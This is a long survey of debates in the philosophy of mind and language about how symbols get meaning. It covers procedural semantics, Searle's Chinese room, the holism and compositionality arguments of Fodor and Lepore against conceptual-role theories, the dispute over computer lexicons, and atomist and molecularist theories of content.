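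In *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* (1982), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished three relations that people had called semantic. The first takes an outward expression, such as a typed sentence, to an internal symbol. The second, procedural consequence, relates the symbol to what the machine does with it. The third, declarative import, relates the symbol to what it stands for. His example is an expression in the programming language LISP that sets the variable A to 2 and adds 1 to it. The expression stands for the number three. When the machine processes it, it returns the numeral "3" and leaves A set to the numeral "2". The numeral "3" is a mark inside the machine, unlike the number three, so a complete account of what the machine does with the expression would still not mention what the expression stands for.

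Smith makes a related point about a program that handles people's finances. The terms in the program stand for data in the machine, and those data stand for people and money. If that is right, a procedure that tests whether a customer is in debt is, strictly speaking, about records, and something else has to connect the records with the customer. Smith also reports that Lewis refused to count translation into an internal language as semantics.

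A defender of procedural semantics can answer that people execute their mental programs as well as compile them. The procedure for "red" could include looking at something or, in a robot, using a camera. Fodor replied that this turns procedural semantics into a version of the verification theory of meaning, because it identifies what "red block" means with a way of telling whether something is a red block. It then has the same problems as that theory, including the one Quine raised about testing single sentences.

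Johnson-Laird complained in the same year that Fodor had attacked a position nobody held. Dennett agrees, and says that Fodor habitually refuted idealized versions of artificial intelligence without looking closely at the programs. The complaint is partly fair, since Johnson-Laird had always wanted to connect words with perception. But Fodor's argument does apply to SHRDLU. Its symbols had no real blocks to refer to, and if a programmer had replaced every "block" with "crate" in the vocabulary and on the screen, the same routines would have run a simulated warehouse.

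The argument is less effective against Sellars, Harman and Block, who all included a symbol's links to perception and action in its role. They might be wrong that these links give symbols their content, but they were not trying to explain content by translation.

### Searle's room and Rapaport's network

John Searle made a more radical objection in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the shapes and copy out others in reply, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Since he follows the program without understanding any Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics answered that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper.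 Searle replied that he could memorize the rules, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. Others suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera, and he answered that the camera would only supply more symbols.

Rapaport accepts that the program only manipulates symbols, but thinks this can be enough. His example is Cassie, a simulated thinker whose mind is a network of nodes linked by labelled connections. When Cassie hears that something is round, the program adds nodes for the thing, for roundness and for the proposition that connects them. When she learns that round things have curved surfaces, it adds a rule linking roundness to the new property. For Rapaport, a node's meaning is its place in the entire network. The network can also include interpretations. If Cassie stores images of round things alongside the word "round", the relation between the word and its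 interpretation becomes another relation inside the network.

On this view, Searle's man fails to understand because the characters have no links to anything else he knows. Rapaport compares him with a patient who carries a message from a doctor to a dentist. The patient can deliver it perfectly without understanding it, whereas the doctor and the dentist can connect it with what they know about medicine. Understanding is then a matter of degree. A thinker who knows only that elephants have trunks knows very little about either, and each further fact gives both nodes more meaning.

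Rapaport cites two examples in which the links between symbols seem to identify what the symbols are about, but both also require something beyond those links. In the first, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum say that someone could rename all the terms in CYC, an enormous database of everyday facts, as G001, G002 and so on, and then work out from the connections what each must originally have been. They say that the person would do this "using our knowledge of the world". In the second, Carnap thought in 1928 that one could identify every station on an unlabelled railway map by the pattern of lines, but the reader would need a real railway to compare the map with.

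The drinks machine shows why something outside the pattern is necessary. Lewis's method keeps the words for inputs and outputs. If someone also replaced "nickel", "dime" and "drink" with variables, the definitions would fit a two-seat cable car that leaves when full as well as the drinks machine. The car waits if one passenger arrives and leaves at once if a couple arrives. If a couple arrives when one passenger is already waiting, the car takes two of the three and leaves the other behind, just as the machine gives back a nickel. Nothing in the pattern makes it about coins instead of passengers. A larger network would have fewer accidental matches, but the mathematician Max Newman had pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit a given structure.

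Rapaport answers that this concerns someone else's knowledge of Cassie, not her own understanding. An observer, Oscar, can say that her word "round" refers to a certain plate, but he does so by relating his representation of her word to his representation of the plate. Cassie has no access to the relation between her nodes and the world, and Rapaport holds that she can understand without such access. That may be right about what understanding is like from the inside, but a theory of content must also account for what makes Cassie's belief true when the plate is round and false when it is square. The relation between her nodes and the plate matters for this, whether or not she has access to it.

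Rapaport embraces holism. He doubts he could find a better argument for it than the ones Fodor and Lepore had criticised, and says he wants instead to paint an attractive picture of it. But if the meaning of a node is its place in the whole network, then each new fact Cassie learns changes the meaning of every node she has, including those in her existing beliefs.

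## Fodor's arguments against functional-role content, 1987–1999

Rapaport embraced holism, but Fodor thought that any theory that leads to it must be wrong. From 1987 onward he argued, often with Ernest Lepore, that theories in which functional role determines content either lead to holism or fail for another reason.

Fodor was a functionalist about attitudes, and he held that thinking is computation over symbols in the brain. He also accepted that causal relations among these symbols can match logical relations among thoughts. If the symbol for "it is raining and it is cold" regularly causes the symbol for "it is raining", a physical process has carried out a valid inference. But he denied that these causal relations give the symbols their content. They explain what a person does with the thought that it is raining, but in his view something else, probably a causal connection with rain,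 makes it a thought about rain.

He cared about this because he wanted to defend everyday explanations of behaviour, such as "he went to the kitchen because he wanted a beer and believed there was one in the fridge". In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he wrote that the collapse of such explanations would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". According to Jones, Mulaire and Stich in *Staving Off Catastrophe* (1991), he thought that a scientific psychology could save them only if it posited states that have causal powers and that are true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. Everyday generalizations about beliefs and desires would also have to be largely true of these states. Holism threatens these generalizations because a generalization about people who believe there is beer in the fridge is useless if no two people ever share that belief.

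### From some inferences to all of them

The argument from role theories to holism is short. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, a paper of 1991, state it roughly as follows:

1. An expression's inferential relations at least partly constitute its meaning.
2. No principled distinction separates the inferential relations that constitute its meaning from those that do not.
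3. Therefore, all of its inferential relations constitute its meaning.

The second premise comes from Quine's attack on analyticity. Fodor and Lepore consider the argument weak because it appears to depend on a slippery slope, a form of reasoning notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, calls it fallacious and compares it to arguing that everyone is bald because nobody can say in a principled way how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald.

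How much this comparison damages the argument depends on what "no principled distinction" means. If it means that the boundary is blurred, the comparison is exact. The inference from "squirrel" to "animal" might clearly help to fix the meaning of "squirrel", and the inference from "squirrel" to "seen in the garden last Tuesday" might clearly not, with many doubtful cases in between. But Fodor and Lepore say they mean that no expression is true or false solely because of what it means, not that the distinction is vague. If so, and if only analytic inferences can constitute meaning, then no inferences constitute meaning. This contradicts the first premise. As Block notes, it would also refute holism, which says that every inference helps to constitute meaning.

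The argument is stronger if its premise is that any place to draw the line would be arbitrary. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, restates it in this form on behalf of his opponents. Role theorists cannot leave out all of a word's inferences, because very many words would then have the same empty meaning. If they cannot justify stopping anywhere between none and all, they must include them all. This version still needs a reason to think that no justifiable stopping point exists. Theorists' failure to justify one so far is weak evidence of that, especially if the relevant differences are in how mental states work, which Quine did not examine.

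It is also unclear from the three steps how strong the conclusion is. In their book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Fodor and Lepore call a property holistic if nothing can have it unless many other things have it too. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, objects that this definition is too weak. A person might need a great many beliefs in order to have any, and yet keep her belief about squirrels while she replaced the others one by one. Ludwig therefore adds that the content of each thought must depend on the content of every other thought of the same kind. If Q(t) is the set of thoughts that someone has at time t, it follows that

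if Q(t) ≠ Q(t′), then Q(t) and Q(t′) have no member in common.

On this view, someone who believes that there are squirrels in the attic cannot keep that belief after learning that the camera battery is flat. Likewise, two people can share one thought only if they share all their thoughts.

### The instability objection

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor defined meaning holism as the view that the content of a belief depends on everything the believer takes to be relevant to its truth. His example is two opera lovers who both say that Maria Callas was a better soprano than Renata Tebaldi. Only one of them thinks that the opinion of Robert J. Lurtsema, a radio presenter, is relevant to the question. If holism is right, they have different beliefs. On this view, no two people ever have the same belief, except perhaps by accident, because no two people agree in every case about what is relevant to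 what, and no one person has the same belief at two different times.

This is the instability objection, which Block calls the "Old Hat", and he shows how it affects disagreement. Suppose that one hiker infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", and another does not. If all of a word's inferences contribute to its meaning, the hikers mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". So if the first accepts "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and the second rejects it, they do not contradict each other, because the sentence means something different to each. They would not be agreeing even if both accepted it, because they would still differ in some other opinion about snakes, and so in what they meant.

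For the same reason, it becomes hard to understand how people change their minds. Someone who believes that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon draws certain conclusions from that belief and stops drawing them when she gives it up. What she now rejects therefore differs from what she used to accept, so it is unclear how she could have reasoned from one to the other. Fodor and Lepore add that translation would be impossible and that nobody could refute a statement, because a critic's words would never mean what the original speaker's did. Communication would also fail if it requires the hearer to end up with the thought that the speaker expressed.

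Fodor thought holism's most serious consequence was for psychology. A law such as "the belief that one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenalin" is supposed to cover everyone who has that belief. According to the holist, there is no single belief that the law could be about.

Block has a partial answer for holists. A law can be about contents in general without specifying any of them. For example, for any action a and any goal g, a person who wants g and believes that a is required for g will try to do a. This law requires one person's desire and belief to concern the same goal at the same time, which a holist can allow, but it does not require two people ever to have exactly the same goal. Block suggests that the statement about danger and adrenalin may not be a law of psychology, just as a statement about slippery rocks falling on cars is not a law of physics. He compares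 mental states, as holists conceive them, with the total states of a computer, each of which includes the contents of every register and every cell on the disk. Any particular total state is rare and brief, but deterministic laws still govern which state comes next.

The answer works for desires and beliefs that someone has at the same time, but many generalizations in psychology compare a person's states at different times. If a woman believes that p and a friend she trusts tells her that p is false, she will usually become less confident that p. This generalization mentions no particular content, but it requires that the belief she is less confident of afterwards have the same content as the one she began with. The holist denies that it does, so replacing a specific belief with a variable does not help.

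Critics also complained that nobody held the view Fodor was attacking. Jones and colleagues call his holist "a straw man". They point out that *Psychosemantics* gives no references for the view, and that the holist it quotes at greatest length is Stephen Stich, one of the three reviewers. Stich had claimed that two beliefs with the same content must have similar beliefs around them, not identical ones. Ludwig also doubts that anyone seriously held extreme holism. He adds that the objection does not show that there are no contents, since holism is a view about what contents are like if there are any.

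The complaint is historically fair, but it does not answer the objection. Fodor claimed that role theorists are committed to the extreme view, whether or not they like it, because they cannot say which differences in role to ignore. Stich's milder view avoids the problem only if someone can explain how similar the surrounding beliefs have to be, and in what respects. The comparison with an election suggests that content might instead depend on all of a person's inferences without changing whenever one of them does, but this reply also requires an account of which changes matter. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, concedes that holism in principle has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but maintains that it can avoid them in practice.

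Fodor and Lepore were themselves not satisfied with the objection. They thought a determined role theorist could accept that nobody ever quite agrees with anyone else, and put up with the strange consequences. So in 1991 they offered an argument that did not depend on those consequences.

### Compositionality and "brown cow"

Their new argument was that the following three claims cannot all be true:

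- The meaning of an expression is its inferential role.
- Language is compositional, which means that the meanings of the parts of a complex expression and the way they are arranged fix the meaning of the whole.
- There is no principled distinction between analytic and synthetic.

Fodor and Lepore thought that most philosophers and cognitive scientists accepted three claims that could not all be true: meaning is compositional, meaning is inferential role, and Quine was right to reject the analytic–synthetic distinction. They would not give up compositionality, because it explains why speakers can understand endlessly many new sentences, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John. They concluded that anyone who agreed with Quine would have to give up the idea that meaning is inferential role.

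Some inferences from the phrase "brown cow" come from its parts. It implies "brown animal" because "cow" implies "animal", and "not a green cow" because "brown" implies "not green". But if someone also thinks that brown cows are dangerous, the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the phrase's role for her too. She does not infer that something is dangerous from its being brown or from its being a cow, but from what she believes about brown cows. Fodor and Lepore conclude that inferential roles are not compositional and therefore cannot be meanings.

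They say that the argument also applies to Field's theory, which defines roles by conditional probabilities. They describe the case without figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. In this example, two farmers, Ann and Ben, each know of 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and ten of the brown things are cows. The table shows how many things of each kind each farmer thinks are dangerous.

| | Ann | Ben |
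|---|---|---|
| Among the 1,000 cows | 10 | 10 |
| Among the 1,000 brown things | 10 | 10 |
| Among the 10 brown cows | 9 | 0 |

Ann thinks that nine brown cows, one other cow and one other brown thing are dangerous. Ben thinks that ten cows of other colours and ten brown things that are not cows are dangerous. If they go by these numbers, both of them will say that

P(dangerous | cow) = 0.01

P(dangerous | brown) = 0.01

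But P(dangerous | brown cow) is 0.9 for Ann and 0 for Ben. No rule could compute the third probability from the first two, because the same inputs, 0.01 and 0.01, would have to give both 0.9 and 0.

Block replies that this example leaves out most of the role. On Field's definition, the role of "this cow is dangerous" also includes its probability given that the cow is brown, which is 0.9 for Ann and 0 for Ben. So this simpler thought already had different roles for Ann and Ben, even though both gave it a probability of 0.01 when they knew nothing else about the cow. The example shows only that two numbers taken from the roles of the parts do not determine the role of the whole.

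Block makes the same point about inferences that do not involve probabilities. The inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" can be part of the role of "snake", which then includes "dangerous if rattling". More generally, he treats the meaning of a sentence as a pair of sets, the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead from it, and the meaning of a word as the set of these pairs for all the sentences that contain it. One can then find the meaning of "Water floats ships" by searching the meaning of "water" for the pair that belongs to that sentence, so the meanings of the parts do fix the meaning of the whole. Block calls this "hyper-compositionality", because each word carries information about the rest of the language.

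McCullagh (2003), in *Do inferential roles compose?*, shows that a more modest addition would be enough. A theorist can give "brown" a rule permitting the inference from "x is brown" to "x is dangerous" in sentences that also say that x is a cow. This looks artificial, but most inferential relations are restricted in some way. Even the inference from "brown" to "coloured" is valid for "John's suit is brown" but invalid for "Nothing in Gerald's room is brown". The theory would not need infinitely many such rules, since a person stores only finitely many beliefs and infers the rest. McCullagh admits that the rule could just as well belong to "cow" as to "brown", but thinks this is harmless because a person would make the same inferences either way.

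McCullagh also notes that a language with "if" and "and" does not need the special rule. Ann can store the belief that if something is brown and a cow then it is dangerous, and draw the inference using these logical words. Fodor and Lepore could accept this description of how Ann reasons, but they are asking whether the stored belief affects what she means by "brown" and "cow", and McCullagh's derivation does not answer that.

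Block's reply shows that total roles can be compositional in the sense that Fodor and Lepore defined, but his recipe does not explain what they wanted compositionality to explain. A child who knows "purple" and "cow" will understand "purple cow" the first time she hears it, presumably because she works out the meaning of the phrase from the meanings of the words. Block's recipe instead builds the meanings of words out of the meanings of sentences, including sentences about purple cows. He accepts that his theory would need a separate account of how people represent meanings and combine them, but says that a purely semantic theory need not provide one. That position is reasonable for a theory of English, but it is harder to defend for a role theorist who hopes to explain how thoughts get their contents, because he is doing psychology as well as semantics.

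Fodor and Lepore respond differently in their 1992 book. They argue that if the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" belongs to the meanings of the words, then "Brown cows are dangerous" is analytic for Ann, and that the idea that all inferences are analytic is "perfectly mad". Block answers that this asserts without argument that holism is false. If the idea is mad because Ann and Ben could then never disagree, Fodor and Lepore are again relying on the instability objection, which they had hoped to do without.

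### Retreating to analytic inferences

A functional-role theorist who does not want every inference to determine meaning can say that only analytic inferences do. The meaning of "brown cow" would then depend on the inference to "animal" but not the one to "dangerous", and it would be built from the meanings of its parts in the ordinary way. Fodor and Lepore agree that this restores compositionality, but they raise two difficulties besides Quine's.

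One objection is that the proposal looks circular. The theorist explains the meaning of "cow" by its analytic inferences, but an inference is analytic when the meanings of its words guarantee that it is valid. We would already need to know what "cow" means to find out which inferences with "cow" are analytic.

Role theories appealed to many philosophers as a way to explain meaning without presupposing it. If a computer or a brain can carry out inferences through causal processes, perhaps the causal relations among its states give them their contents. But if only analytic inferences determine content, the theorist also has to explain in causal terms what makes an inference analytic. Ann's brain moves from "cow" to "animal" and from "brown cow" to "dangerous", and both are causal transitions. Nobody had proposed a causal difference between them that would make only the first analytic.

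Compositionality does provide some analytic inferences for free. If the meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow", then the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" is surely analytic. But this depends on the structure of the phrase, and does not help with the inference from "cow" to "animal". It would help if "cow" itself had hidden parts, so that the mind represented cows with a complex symbol that included the symbol for animals. In that case, however, "cow" would have a definition, and Fodor thought that hardly any words do. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, summarize the case that he made in his 1998 book. Most words resist definition, and psychological research on how people process words counts against the hypothesis that they unpack them into complex mental expressions. Prototypes, which are representations of typical examples, do not compose.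 (A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is not a typical pet and arguably not a typical fish.)

Block agrees that role theorists should not retreat to analytic inferences, because there are too few of them. "Cats are grown-up kittens" and "Dogs are grown-up puppies" may both be analytic, but without the words "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "puppy", they have the same form and nothing in them distinguishes cats from dogs. A theorist who added what dogs look like to the role of "dog" would find it hard to justify excluding the inference from "dog" to "barks" on the ground that it is not analytic.

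Boghossian's *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?* (1993) defends the view that only some inferences fix meaning. Boghossian agrees with Block that total roles do not violate compositionality, but rejects them because of the problems about changing one's mind, translation and psychological laws. He thinks the charge of circularity is aimed at a theory nobody would hold. Role theorists cannot just say that the meaning of "cow" consists in its analytic inferences. They have to find a property that the right inferences have and the others lack, and describe it without mentioning meaning. Finding one would remove the circularity and, if the property is causal, the difficulty about causes as well. This is correct, but role theorists still have to find the property, and Boghossian admits that no one has come close to saying which inferences fix the meaning of an expression.

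He also argues that Fodor and Lepore are not entitled to deny that there are analytic inferences. Anyone who thinks there are facts about meaning should accept that there are facts about whether two expressions mean the same. If the expressions e and e′ mean the same, the inference from "This is e" to "This is e′" is valid because of their meanings. Fodor and Lepore make the same point in their book with an invented word. If "dog" means dog because dogs cause people to say it, and dogs cause people to say "shmog" in the same way, then "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" is true because of what the words mean. So the causal theories they prefer also imply that some sentences are analytic.

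Perhaps Fodor and Lepore meant only that nobody can know analytic truths without investigating the world, as the book suggests in one place. But role theorists need not claim that anyone can know, without such investigation, which inferences fix meaning. In their reply to Boghossian, Fodor and Lepore proposed instead that Quine had ruled out any inference whose acceptance makes a speaker's words mean what they do. Boghossian answered that this claim begs the question because it is simply the denial of inferential-role semantics, and that they then had no need to mention compositionality or cows.

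Boghossian also rejects an assumption shared by the whole debate, that an inference that fixes meaning must be analytic. A theorist might decide that a speaker means dog by "dog" only if she is prepared to infer "animal" from it. It would follow that the speaker must treat the inference as valid, but not that it is valid, let alone valid because of what the words mean. A mistaken inference could fix meaning in the same way. Medieval speakers, for example, might have had to be prepared to infer that stars circle the earth in order to mean star by their word for stars, but that would not have made the inference valid.

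Block also separates fixing meaning from being analytic, but his reason is that he takes inferential roles to explain only narrow content, the content that depends on nothing outside the thinker. He imagines a planet where people use "water" for water, as we do, but where water is very rare and most of what they call "liquid" consists of slippery grains. The inference from "water" to "liquid" could have the same place in their thinking as in ours, yet their sentence "Water is a liquid" would be false. If narrow content is neither true nor false until one specifies the surroundings, it cannot be true because of meaning. Boghossian doubts that this makes a difference. He thinks Quine would have objected just as much to a sentence that people could properly assert because of its meaning alone, whether or not one called it true.

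If Boghossian and Block are right to separate the two notions, a molecularist can accept Quine's view that no sentence is analytic and still hold that some inferences fix meaning. The arbitrariness problem remains, because the molecularist must say what sets those inferences apart. Fodor and Lepore concluded that, unless someone can rescue analyticity, theorists should look for meaning in a connection between symbols and the world. They said in 1991 that they were not recommending this, and that many linguists would have good reason to dislike it. If words get their meanings one at a time from things in the world, there are no relations of meaning between words for linguists to study.

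### The dispute over Pustejovsky's lexicon

In the 1990s the argument moved to computer dictionaries. The computational linguist James Pustejovsky proposed in *The Generative Lexicon* (1995) that a program's entry for a word should contain structured information about the thing the word stands for, including its purpose. The entry for "beer" would include the fact that people normally drink it. A program given the sentence "John wants a beer" could then infer that John wants to drink one, without needing a special sense of "wants" for drinks.

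Fodor and Lepore attacked this in "The Emptiness of the Lexicon". Wilks, in *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, reports that they thought the entry for "dog" should say only that it means DOG, where the capitals name a concept or whatever else the word stands for. They allowed some expansion of a word's meaning if it did not depend on the content of neighbouring words. For example, a program could always replace "wants a beer" with "wants to have a beer", because the same rule applies to anything anyone wants.

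Wilks had built language-processing programs since the early 1970s and counted himself a long-standing member of the movement that Fodor and Lepore were criticising. He objects that their rule gives poor results. It turns "I want a rest" into "I want to have a rest", but this works only because "have a rest" is a set phrase unrelated to possession. Applied to "I want love", the rule produces something ambiguous and absurd. He adds that both rules are guesses about what is normally the case rather than matters of logic, since a person can want a beer without wanting to drink it, and that Pustejovsky's is the more useful guess.

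Fodor and Lepore also disagreed with Pustejovsky about the verb "bake". Baking a cake creates it, whereas baking a potato only heats it. Pustejovsky gave "bake" a single sense and let the program infer the difference from the entry for "cake", which labels it an artifact. Fodor and Lepore replied that "bake a cake" is itself ambiguous, because one can put a finished cake in the oven, and that on Pustejovsky's theory someone who baked a trolley car would be making one. Wilks answered that putting a finished cake in the oven is warming it up, not baking it, and that the rule was meant only for food.

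Wilks seems right about cakes. But the restriction to food is extra knowledge about the world, and more will be needed. A frozen pizza is both an artifact and a food, yet someone who bakes one has not made it. The entry could mention that factories make frozen pizzas, but then it would be hard to say what an entry should leave out. This does not bother Wilks, who says that researchers in his field cannot accept a firm line between dictionary entries and knowledge of the world, and that the analytic-synthetic distinction has fared no better. Some programs stored a thing's normal use in the entry for its word, and others in a separate description of typical situations. Some researchers thought that a good program should work even if the same information was in several places.

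Wilks's main complaint is that an entry giving DOG as the meaning of "dog" is uninformative. It looks informative because DOG resembles an English word. If the symbol is arbitrary, G00971 would do just as well, and a German speaker who read that "dog" means G00971 would learn nothing about dogs. A dictionary of such entries would be pointless, since a program could produce it by putting every word in capitals. Wilks instead says that meaning is "best thought of as other words". This makes dictionaries circular, but he thinks that is harmless if the circles are large. A reader who looks up "furze" and finds "gorse", then looks up "gorse" and finds "furze", has wasted her time, but a longer route will usually teach her something.

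Fodor and Lepore could reply that their entry was not meant to teach anyone anything. On Fodor's view, the symbol DOG gets its content from a connection with dogs, and a thinker can use it without looking it up. The point about arbitrary symbols also applies to Pustejovsky's entries, since a programmer could replace "drink", "food" and "artifact" with numbers and the program would run as before. The German speaker would find the numbered dictionary equally useless, however large its circles of definitions were.

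The usefulness of such programs therefore does not decide between the two theories of content. The successes Wilks mentions in machine translation and in extracting information from text are good evidence that a program needs to know what people do with beer, but it would need to know this even if its symbol for beer got its meaning from something other than that knowledge. The programs do give some support to the claim that there is no principled distinction between the inferences that fix meaning and the rest. Their designers could classify the fact that people drink beer as part of the meaning or as general knowledge, and as far as Wilks could see, the choice made no important difference.

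## Ways of avoiding or living with holism, 1981–2006

Fodor and Lepore's argument from role theories to holism has two premises, and a philosopher can avoid the conclusion by rejecting either. Atomists reject the first, that inferential relations are part of meaning, and molecularists reject the second, that there is no principled way to choose among them. Other philosophers accepted holism, or something close to it, and tried to show that people can still share beliefs and disagree. Block applied holism to only one of two components of meaning. Akeel Bilgrami held that the holistic meanings are not the ones people use in conversation, and Robert Brandom based meaning on the inferences people ought to make rather than the ones they do make.

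### Atomism and the disjunction problem

An atomist has to explain what connects a symbol with the things it is about, without mentioning other symbols. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) began with the sense in which smoke means fire. By his definition, a state r carries the information that s is F, for someone with background knowledge k, if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

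So smoke carries the information that there is a fire only where nothing else produces smoke.

Suppose that a toad has a neural state, X, that makes it snap at insects. Flies cause 95 per cent of its occurrences and bees cause the rest. Then

P(fly | X) = 0.95

P(fly or bee | X) = 1

and X carries the information that there is a fly or a bee, but not that there is a fly. If a state's content is the information it carries, a toad that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

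Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. It arises for any theory on which a symbol means whatever causes it, because whatever causes the symbol in an apparent error becomes part of its meaning. The problem can also arise without error. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content* (1991), points out that a thought about platypuses can lead someone to think that cows are mammals. She has not mistaken anything for a cow, yet the theory implies that her symbol for cows means "cow or thought about a platypus", which it does not.

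Dretske's solution was to look at how the thinker acquired the symbol X. During training, a teacher makes sure that only flies cause X, which gives X the function of responding to flies. If a bee causes X after training, X is false. Similarly, a developer trains an image classifier on labelled photographs and counts it as an error if the finished program labels a bee as a fly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a bee would also have caused X during the training if one had flown past. The training therefore fits "fly or bee" as well as "fly". The teacher had only flies in mind, but a theory that appeals to her intentions explains one content by another. The classifier's labels have the same weakness, since they record what its developers wanted. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988),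 Dretske added that learning has to give the state control of a movement because of what the state indicates. This may help if bees have stung the toad, but not if it has eaten both flies and bees without ill effects.

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, does not mention training. X means fly if:

1. It is a law that flies cause X.
2. Anything else that causes X does so only because flies do, whereas flies would still cause X if the other thing did not.
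3. The dependence in condition 2 holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. Suppose that bees cause X only because the toad takes them for flies. If flies no longer caused X, bees would not either, but if the toad learned to tell bees from flies, flies would still cause X. So X means fly, and the toad makes an error when a bee causes X. Condition 3 excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, but salivation does not mean food.

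These conditions involve no other symbols, so they allow a mind to have only one belief. Block reports that Fodor insisted that such "punctate minds" were possible. A camera with a single detector could then have a state that meant "fly", provided that the dependence held.

It is hard to see what would make the camera's response to bees depend on its response to flies. Suppose that the camera enters state X whenever something small, dark and winged goes past. An engineer can make it ignore bees by adding a test for stripes, or just as easily make it ignore flies by reversing the test, so neither response depends on the other. She could also produce X by writing a number into the camera's memory, whether or not flies still produced it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the same problem for brains in 1994, since an electrode could presumably cause X in a toad that no longer responded to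 flies. An atomist might say that the toad's response to bees depends on its response to flies because it mistakes bees for flies, but this assumes that X already means fly.

Boghossian also objects that Fodor's theory ties content too closely to what a thinker can tell apart. He imagines a substance, found in traces in lakes and rivers, that differs noticeably from water only in gravitational fields so strong that nobody could survive long enough to take a measurement. Intuitively, "water" does not refer to this substance, just as "gold" does not refer to the iron pyrites in some samples of gold. But in any possible situation where water would cause a person to think "water", the other substance would too, so on the theory the word applies to both. By the same reasoning, a camera that could never distinguish flies from good plastic copies could not have a state that meant only fly.

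The most important objection for the dispute about holism concerns the thinker's other beliefs. In Boghossian's example, someone sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks "magpie" because she believes there are no currawongs in Australia. Someone else might think it because the Pope has said this bird is a magpie and she believes whatever the Pope says. Given suitable beliefs, almost anything can cause almost any thought. Fodor agreed, and used the point to answer critics who suggested that a symbol for cows might really mean some pattern of stimulation at the senses. He replied that there is no definite pattern for it to mean, because a thinker with the right theory can spot a cow from the slightest whiff or glimpse.

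Fodor replied that beliefs help connect a symbol with the world but are not part of its content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he thought people's symbol for dogs responds to dogs only because they know such things as what dogs look like and that they bark. But he regarded this as a fact about how people are engineered. In his view, someone with completely different beliefs could have the same concept, as long as her beliefs also kept her symbol connected with dogs.

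This is a good reply to anyone who infers holism about content directly from the role of beliefs, but it is less helpful to a theorist who wants to say in purely physical terms which connection fixes the content. Boghossian argues that asymmetric dependence requires a possible situation in which only magpies cause the symbol for magpies. Because beliefs can lead to that symbol from so many other things, he thinks nobody could ever know that a given physical description picked out such a situation. The dependence might still exist, but an engineer could not use it to find out what her machine's symbols meant. If she excluded the misleading beliefs by describing what they were about, she would be relying on the contents of other symbols.

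Atomism also seems most plausible for words like "fly" and "magpie". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism notes that a causal theory seems ill-suited to "of", "quickly" and "unless", because nobody says these words in response to coming across an instance of one.

### Molecularism and the rules for "and"

Molecularism does best with logical words. Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) gives conditions for having a concept. Those for conjunction involve the same inferences as Harman's: from p and q to "p and q", and from "p and q" to each of its parts. A thinker has the concept of conjunction if she finds these inferences "primitively compelling", which means roughly that she finds them compelling because of their form, and not because she has derived them from something else.

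Peacocke then takes the content of "and" to be whatever makes the inferences preserve truth. A word that joins two sentences could assign truth values to the result in sixteen ways, since there are four combinations of true and false and two possible results for each. The inference to "p and q" preserves truth only if "p and q" is true when both parts are true, and the inferences from it to each part preserve truth only if it is false when either part is false. Only one of the sixteen assignments meets these requirements. The thinker's other beliefs play no role in fixing this content, so two people whose other beliefs differ widely can both mean *and* by "and".

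Not every set of rules determines a content. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", which permits the inference from p to "p tonk q" and from "p tonk q" to q. These rules let anyone infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "it is raining". If p is true and q is false, the first rule requires "p tonk q" to be true and the second requires it to be false, so none of the sixteen truth tables for a two-place connective fits both rules. It would be easy to write a program that followed the rules for "tonk", but the symbol would not stand for anything. Boghossian also thinks that accepting certain rules gives logical words their meanings, so he has to explain which rules can do this.

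No similarly short list of inferences seems to fix the meaning of "squirrel". Molecularists still have to explain why some inferences contribute to a word's meaning and others do not, but Michael Devitt argues in *Coming to Our Senses* (1996) that this demand for a principled distinction is less threatening than it sounds. A hammer's shape helps make it a hammer and its colour does not, yet nobody concludes that all its properties must matter because some do. Devitt thinks a word's meaning is constituted by the properties that serve our purposes in ascribing meanings, such as explaining what people do and learning about the world from what they say. On his view, which properties these are is an empirical question, so Quine's doubts about truths that anyone could know by reflecting on meanings are irrelevant.

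This answers the slippery-slope argument, but the appeal to purposes may not settle where to draw the line. If someone runs away from squirrels because she thinks they carry plague, that belief is essential to explaining her behaviour. Devitt can say that it explains her behaviour as a belief about squirrels, without being part of what she means by "squirrel". That seems natural, but it relies on our already being able to distinguish what she means from what she believes.

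Élisabeth Pacherie, in *Holophobia* (1994), suggests that a molecularist does not need a real distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. The thinker's cognitive system only has to treat some sentences as if they were analytic and others as if they were synthetic. Fodor later considered two minds that differ only in that one stores "whales are mammals" as a rule of meaning and the other stores it as general knowledge. He doubted that this would lead to any further difference between them.

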